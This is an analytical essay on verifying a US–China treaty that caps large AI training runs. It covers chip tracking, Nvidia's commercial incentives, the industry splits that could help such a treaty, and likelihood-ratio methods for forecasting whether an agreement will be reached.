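Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends first excluding computers too weak for large training runs, so inspectors can ignore most of the world's machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the remaining work into three tasks, each depending on different companies.

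- **Watching declared data centers.** Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to see what the chips were doing, and could rerun some of the work to check what the owner reported. Labs and cloud providers would have to let them in. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, chips that inspectors can't check must stay switched off.
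- **Following new chips.** Governments would track each processor from the factory to a monitored building. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory they need. With so few suppliers, governments could even halt production if tracking failed.
- **Finding chips already sold.** The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, but they may miss smaller ones.

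Labs can open their own buildings to inspectors, but they don't know where distributors send processors. Governments would need chipmakers' sales records and location checks to find out. If every lab supported the cap but the chipmakers resisted it, governments would learn a lot about the companies that wanted the treaty but little about buyers trying to evade it.

Governments could force chipmakers to cooperate, but they would first have to pass a law, and Nvidia has powerful political allies. *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes President Trump saying "We have to let him get back to business" two days before Huang testified to the Senate about smuggled chips. The treaty would also need cooperation from companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where American labs have much less influence.

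Koopmanschap and Barten assess whether the checks are technically possible but do not consider commercial obstacles, which could be large. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data center products a year. If a cap reduced those sales by 25%, Nvidia would lose roughly $108 billion in annual revenue and, at its current margin, $80 billion in gross profit.

A treaty could offer Nvidia the Chinese market in return. Huang valued that market at $50 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Even if Nvidia won all of it, a cap that cut its other sales by more than about 12 percent would leave the company worse off. The market has probably grown since then, but Nvidia would have to share it with Huawei.

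Allowing the sale of powerful chips to China is the concession most likely to win over Nvidia, but it could lose the treaty its strongest supporter, Amodei. He still opposes selling China such chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

A narrower cap would cost chipmakers less. In March 2026, Network World reported Nvidia's view that inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, is now the main work of data centers. The draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models. But the same chips can often be used for both training and inference, so inspectors would have to check far more machines than under a ban on both. To address this, the draft treaty would restrict the connections between chips, which Nvidia also sells, so that the chips can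 serve users but can't easily train a large model together.

### Verification as a product

A chipmaker might accept a cap if governments also required chips that could verify their own location and use, and if it could supply them before its rivals did. Nvidia moved some way toward this position in November 2026.

Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" about the bill's location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) contrasts this with the position of the chip industry's trade association, which called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Foster's account is secondhand, and Nvidia didn't confirm it.

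On November 30, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional location tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Department audits use the tool's records and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. That is only about half of 1 percent of the AI chips Epoch AI counted.

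Nvidia announced this a day before Huang faced Congress over smuggling. At the Senate hearing that week, the committee's Republican chairman asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. Like DuPont in 1986, Nvidia faced a credible threat of rules at home and then found a technical problem easier to solve. Huang conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia seems to be hedging, so it may lose interest once Congress does.

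Nvidia also seems unlikely to profit from a mandate. In Kennard's model, a firm gains from a rule only if compliance costs its competitors much more than it costs the firm. Reuters reported that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, so Google might be ready to comply first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a small team that built a location check for Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks with ordinary software. If a check is that easy to build, AMD and Huawei can build one too.

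Nvidia doesn't charge for its tool either, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Most of the companies that would earn money from location checks are much smaller. Perlo's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026) reports that firms that track shipments of sensitive technology back the Chip Security Act. In their paper *The Chip Security Act* (2026), ASF and GeoComply, which checks where online gamblers are, urge Congress to pass the bill.

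Replacing old chips could bring in more money, because owners would need new ones if a treaty kept unverifiable chips switched off. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, replacing a tenth of the world's AI chips would bring in about $60 billion. Nvidia would earn that only once, while the cap in the earlier calculation would cost it $108 billion in sales every year. A software update that made old chips verifiable would remove most of the demand for replacements.

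A location check also doesn't show what a chip is computing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* emphasizes that the bill doesn't require kill switches, which Nvidia strongly opposes. Several of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include kill switches. Nvidia could therefore support location checks and still oppose a cap.

### Candidates for the substitute

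The CFC substitutes did the same job for the same customers, and the companies that made CFCs could sell the substitutes at a higher price. Nothing in AI meets all of these conditions, but four candidates meet some of them.

**Existing models** could still earn labs money if they couldn't train stronger ones, and they could run on machines that cloud providers already own. The AI Futures Project's 70 percent rule would protect this income. But competitors would catch up once the leading models stopped improving, and prices would fall. Labs could get around the rule by paying an outside company to generate training data and counting that as serving customers, so the proposal forbids them to buy such data.

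**Verifiable chips** would let trade in processors continue under a treaty, but a location check does none of the computing that customers pay for. China might not trust American chips that report their own location. Nellis and Martina, in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, report that software experts consider location checks possible without weakening security, but Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about back doors. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, and that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing these systems.

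**Narrow models** do one job well. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. A treaty could exempt such systems, which would give labs something new to develop. But narrow models have smaller markets, and many customers pay for a general model because it can do thousands of jobs.

**Compensation** would replace the lost income instead of the product. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) argues that the fund for developing countries did more than any other part of the Montreal Protocol's design. That fund has spent only a few billion dollars in over 30 years, far less than Nvidia now earns in a quarter. Money could help persuade a poorer country to join, but no government is likely to compensate the chip industry for its lost income.

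### The most useful splits

A split helps a treaty most when it wins over companies that the treaty can't work without. By that standard, the most useful splits had barely begun to form by December 2026.

1. **Chip companies against each other, over verification.** A cap depends on these firms. If one of them said strict checks were practical and wanted its competitors to face them too, it would come close to playing DuPont's part. Google is the likeliest candidate, since it already tracks its own chips and earns most of its money elsewhere.
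2. **Data center owners against chipmakers, over a cap.** A shortage of new chips would raise the value of machines that cloud providers already own, and inspectors need access to those machines. This ranks lower because the owners also want to expand, and because they can't help inspectors find chips that someone else has hidden.
3. **Leading labs against labs that are catching up, over testing.** This split already exists, and the supporters own many of the models that governments would test. Meta and SpaceX helped stop a common tester in Washington, however, and no large Chinese developer publicly campaigns for one.
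4. **Closed-model labs against chipmakers, over pace.** The labs could slow down themselves, and their warnings make the danger harder to dismiss. But their rivals would want proof, which depends partly on tracking chips, and Nvidia has more to lose from a slowdown than from any test.
5. **Closed-model labs against open-weight developers, over publishing.** This was the loudest dispute of 2026, but it would probably help a treaty least. OpenAI and Google publicly sided with the open-weight developers, and the rule would fall hardest on Chinese companies, whose government would have to agree to it.

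## How far a split should move a forecast

A forecaster who sees AI companies arguing over regulation would want to know how often industries were divided before treaties succeeded and how often before they failed, but researchers have rarely counted this. Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011), in *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, found many studies of how politics shapes national environmental policy but only a few of how it shapes treaties. Most of the large studies of business and politics are also about domestic policy, and they support business-conflict theory less than the ozone treaty does.

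### What large samples show

Unity alone does not seem to make business powerful. *American Business and Political Power* (Smith, 2000) used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify issues on which business agreed, then compared the results of postwar lawmaking in the US Congress with public opinion and elections. Business tended to lose on these issues unless it had public support. According to a review by Wilson (2001), Smith found that business was more likely to win when it was less cohesive.

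Smith's explanation is that companies unite over issues such as taxes, air pollution and product liability, which also attract the press, unions and public interest groups. Politicians worry about these issues because voters hear about them. On many technical questions, business has no serious opponent. An issue's prominence could therefore explain both the unity and the defeat, so the defeats don't show that an industry does better by quarreling. Wilson also thought some of Smith's conclusions relied too heavily on statistics about hard-to-measure things such as public opinion.

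*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) compared what interest groups wanted from 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010 with what they got. Business did worse than citizen groups, largely because it was often defending existing rules against EU institutions that wanted to change them. It did better when a proposal caused little conflict.

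Both studies mainly compare business with its opponents outside business. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to the question of division. The researchers chose organizations at random from American lobbying reports, with the most active ones most likely to be picked, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years.

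Companies opposed each other on most of the 98 issues. Policy did not change on 58 of the issues, changed modestly on 13, and changed significantly on 27. Whether a side faced organized opposition had no statistically significant effect on its success.

The position of the president's administration mattered much more. Defenders of an existing policy had an estimated 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was.

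In *Interest Group Competition on Federal Agency Rules* (2007), McKay and Yackee studied competition between lobbyists at a later stage, when agencies write detailed rules. They analyzed interest groups' comments on 40 proposed federal rules and found that when one side dominated the comments, agencies tended to move the final rule in its direction. This fits part of business-conflict theory, since a divided industry can't dominate the comments. But balanced comments only leave officials free to choose, and they may choose to do nothing.

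Only one of these studies, Genovese's *Sectors, Pollution, and Trade* (2019), is about treaty talks. Genovese used a computer model to sort the language in 73 statements that business associations submitted to the UN climate negotiations between 2007 and 2014. Associations from industries that both polluted and traded heavily used vaguer language, while those from trading industries that polluted less wrote more specifically about markets, costs and risks.

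Genovese then compared 173 government positions from 115 countries, from two periods between 2001 and 2011. Governments were less cooperative when their countries had industries that both polluted and traded heavily, especially as exporters. Neither an industry's emissions nor its trade predicted a government's position by itself. Denmark, whose factories export renewable energy equipment, scored about half a point higher than Iceland, which exports aluminum, on a scale about 3.5 points wide.

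These results suggest that a government's position depends on which industries its country has, whether or not those industries disagree. But Genovese did not measure division within an industry or whether the talks succeeded. Also, 68 of the 73 business statements came from associations based in OECD countries, which are mostly rich.

### Three traps in the record

Historians can list the negotiations that failed, but not the treaties that officials never proposed because they expected every company to object. The industries in those missing cases probably looked united, since companies have little reason to reveal their differences before a rule is under discussion. If so, the recorded cases make splits look more common before failures than they were, and therefore less useful as a sign of success. Baumgartner and colleagues partly avoided this problem by sampling the issues lobbyists were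 working on, including ones Congress ignored, though they still missed issues that nobody lobbied about.

Firms may also split because they expect an agreement. DuPont changed its position after a court had set deadlines for American rules, and Duke Energy backed a climate bill when its executives thought some limit was coming. Genovese notes that companies exposed to trade could favor a treaty if they expected rules at home anyway. But Genovese doubts that this was common in the years the study covers, because few national climate policies were strict.

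A split that follows from expectations can still help a forecaster, as a falling barometer helps predict rain without causing it. But the split adds little if the forecaster already knows what the firms know. Someone who raised their forecast because of the court's deadlines in May 1986 should not have raised it by the same amount again when DuPont reacted to them that September.

The third trap is that companies' public statements may differ from their lobbying. Genovese observes that businesses almost never openly reject climate cooperation, so the study treats vagueness as a sign of reluctance. People inside a company can disagree too. Cathie Jo Martin's *Stuck in Neutral* (2000), which Wilson also reviewed, draws on hundreds of interviews with companies' government relations executives. Martin found considerable support for national health insurance, yet talks between business and the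 Clinton administration's health reformers failed. Martin blamed small firms' influence in the big business associations and rejected the possibility that these executives were more liberal than their bosses. An AI lab's policy staff could still sound keener on a treaty than its board is.

### Calculating with a likelihood ratio

Before using a split as evidence, a forecaster has to decide what counts as one. In 2013 the sociologist Mark Mizruchi argued that American corporate leaders had become too divided to act together. Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or Is There Continuing Corporate Dominance?*, looked at much the same history and concluded that these leaders remained united on their major goals, including lower taxes and weaker unions. Forecasters could disagree about AI companies in the same way, because the companies are divided over testing but largely agree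 that America should stay ahead of China.

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears before an agreement than before a failure to agree. The following counts are invented. Suppose that 10 past negotiations ended in agreement and 10 failed, and that the industry was split before 8 of the agreements and 6 of the failures. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33. A forecaster can then apply it with this formula:

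**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose the forecaster starts with a 5 percent chance of a substantive agreement on AI, which is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 1.33 gives 0.070, which is a probability of 6.6 percent.

The change is small, which is easier to see in whole numbers. At a 5 percent success rate, 200 attempts at a treaty would produce 10 agreements and 190 failures. Splits would come before 8 of the agreements and 114 of the failures, so only 8 of the 122 attempts with a split would succeed, or 6.6 percent. When failures are this common, a sign can come before most agreements and still be followed by failure most of the time.

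A more specific sign might appear before 4 of the 10 agreements and 2 of the 10 failures. That ratio of 2 raises the forecast from 5 percent to 9.5 percent. The sign would miss most of the agreements, but it is better evidence than a split because it rarely comes before a failure.

In the same invented data, the industry was united before 2 agreements and 4 failures, a ratio of 0.5, which would lower a 5 percent forecast to 2.6 percent. A united industry would therefore be stronger evidence against an agreement than a divided industry would be for one.

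A ratio based on such small counts can be misleading. If one fewer agreement and one more failure had involved a split, the ratio would be exactly 1, and knowing about a split would not help predict the outcome. The six historical cases compared earlier can't provide a better estimate, because the industry was split in all of them.

The counts from Baumgartner and colleagues allow a similar calculation with real data, though for American policy instead of treaties. Policy changed significantly within four years on 27 of their 98 issues. The administration had actively sought change on 8 of those 27 and on 4 of the other 71. The first rate is about 5.3 times the second, enough to raise a 5 percent forecast to about 22 percent.

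That probably overstates what a president's support would do for an AI treaty, which also needs support from the Senate and other governments. Presidents may also choose issues they expect to win on. Still, the gap is large enough that a forecaster should usually give more weight to a change in the White House's position than to another open letter from companies.

Forecasters can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 2, would raise a 5 percent forecast to about 17 percent. If a chipmaker and a lab both changed their positions because Congress was about to act, the second change would add much less than the first.

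How far a split should move a forecast also depends on what the forecast already includes. The dispute among American AI companies was well known by December 2026, so anyone who made a forecast then had probably taken it into account, and more of the same quarreling should not move that forecast.

### Signs that deserve more weight

The best signs would rarely appear if an agreement were going to fail, usually because they remove a practical obstacle or require a company to give something up. The ratios in this table are rough judgments, since nobody has measured them.

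| Sign | Rough ratio | A 5% forecast becomes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major chipmaker accepts mandatory checks on how its chips are used | 3 | 14% | Consultation responses, testimony |
| China and the United States put matching duties on their own firms | 3 | 14% | Draft regulations, technical standards |
| A large firm backs a binding text that its trade association opposes | 2 | 9.5% | Consultation responses, association membership |
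| Labs that asked for rules join the firms opposing them | 0.5 | 2.6% | Joint letters, donations |
| The American president actively opposes binding limits | 0.5 | 2.6% | Official statements, instructions to negotiators |

**A chipmaker accepting verification** would remove a practical obstacle to a cap on computing power, but only if the company didn't control the checks and they showed what a chip was doing as well as where it was. Nvidia's decision in November to make foreign cloud companies use its location tool meets neither condition.

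A detailed response to a government consultation would be good evidence of such a change. American agencies post most responses on a public website, regulations.gov. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the 2,664 most substantive of 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI. The researchers had to file freedom of information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not published.

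Tran and colleagues also found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, after adjusting for comment length. A chipmaker that submitted test results and a timetable for installing verification would therefore stand out from one that merely supported "responsible security". Comments on the new cloud rule are due by January 19, 2027, and will be an early opportunity to look for such detailed submissions.

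Consultation responses are better evidence of what a company wants than of what a government will do. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a public comment, they made no related change to the binding text. They often cited a comment in order to reject it, which helped them defend the rule in court.

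A firm that breaks with its trade association loses some influence with the rest of its industry, which is why some oil companies hid their support for methane rules. Associations also find it hard to compromise, because Martin found that an American business group that makes concessions risks losing members to a rival that calls the concessions a betrayal. A company's support should count for more if the company names a particular bill or treaty text, because almost any company can endorse "international cooperation".

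Associations' websites often list their members, and companies sometimes announce that they are leaving. Four companies left the US Chamber of Commerce over climate policy in 2009, and the Chamber didn't change its position. Companies and local chambers later cut or suspended ties with it when its positions on climate, tobacco and guns were out of step with public opinion (TriplePundit, 2020). The Chamber showed signs of change from 2018. Departures may therefore take years to have an effect, if they have one.

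A company's memberships alone can be an ambiguous sign of its position. Domhoff points out that some large corporations had directors in both moderate and ultraconservative policy groups. A company that praises a treaty while paying dues to an association that opposes it is probably hedging.

Lobbying filings can help test what companies say in public. American companies must report every quarter which issues they lobbied on and how much they spent, but they don't have to say which side they took. If Google reported lobbying on the Chip Security Act, for example, it could be for or against the bill. Baumgartner and colleagues used filings to choose whom to interview and to measure each side's resources, but relied on interviews and public documents to learn what each side wanted.

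Donations show more clearly who is on which side, because the groups that spend the money usually support or oppose particular candidates. But executives can give personally, and nonprofits can often keep their donors secret. The two networks that spent $79 million on the 2026 elections fought mainly over American law, so a donation to either is weak evidence about a treaty. It would be stronger evidence if a company kept funding supporters of binding limits after they had lost power.

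Matching moves in China would address the obstacle that no split within the American industry can remove. For example, Washington might require Nvidia's chips to report their location, and Beijing might impose the same duty on Huawei within a few months. Or both governments might require their labs to admit outside evaluators. A legal duty would count for more than a pledge that companies signed at a summit.

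Forecasters have fewer records to check in China. Regulators there publish draft rules and technical standards, but generally not the companies' responses. Because the party leadership can overrule any company, changes between a draft and the final rule are more informative than what DeepSeek or Alibaba says in public. Reports from the US–China dialogue on AI could also show whether officials have begun to discuss inspections.

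Countries could also adopt matching rules instead of signing a treaty. *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Dietz, Marchiori and Tavoni, 2012) presents a mathematical model in which business and environmental groups lobby their own governments. In the model, lobbying could give countries more reason to act separately but in parallel. If the United States and China each regulated their own labs without promising each other anything, AI development might become safer, but a forecast of a substantive agreement would still be wrong.

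### Signs that would lower the forecast

The clearest warning from industry would be companies uniting against rules again. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might drop their requests for mandatory testing, or sign a joint letter with Meta and Nvidia against any binding limit. Companies that had only been hedging would probably switch first. Less openly, the labs could keep their public positions but stop lobbying for them, while funding candidates who oppose regulation.

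How much unity among companies should change the forecast depends on why they united. If they did so because Congress was about to pass a strict law, their unity would be partly a sign that regulation was close. Smith's findings suggest that such an industry could still lose if the public was paying attention, and Dietz and colleagues note that governments have passed much environmental legislation despite business opposition. Unity when nobody was threatening to regulate would be a worse sign for a treaty.

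Supporters of an agreement could also work against each other. On 22 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, rival camps wanted different changes, which further reduced the chance of any change. In AI, one lab might insist on a treaty that keeps export controls on China while another backs one that relaxes them. Both would count as supporters of international rules, but governments could not satisfy both.

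Active opposition from the White House would probably reduce the chance of an agreement more than any of this. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that when the administration defended an existing policy, the chance of change within two years fell from 24 percent to 6 percent. Of the 18 issues on which it did so, only 3 saw significant change within four years.

A forecast should also fall a little when an expected sign fails to appear. In the invented example, the specific sign was missing before 6 of the 10 agreements and 8 of the 10 failures, a ratio of 0.75. If no major chipmaker supported mandatory checks in any of several government consultations on verifying chips, the same ratio would lower a 5 percent forecast to 3.8 percent.
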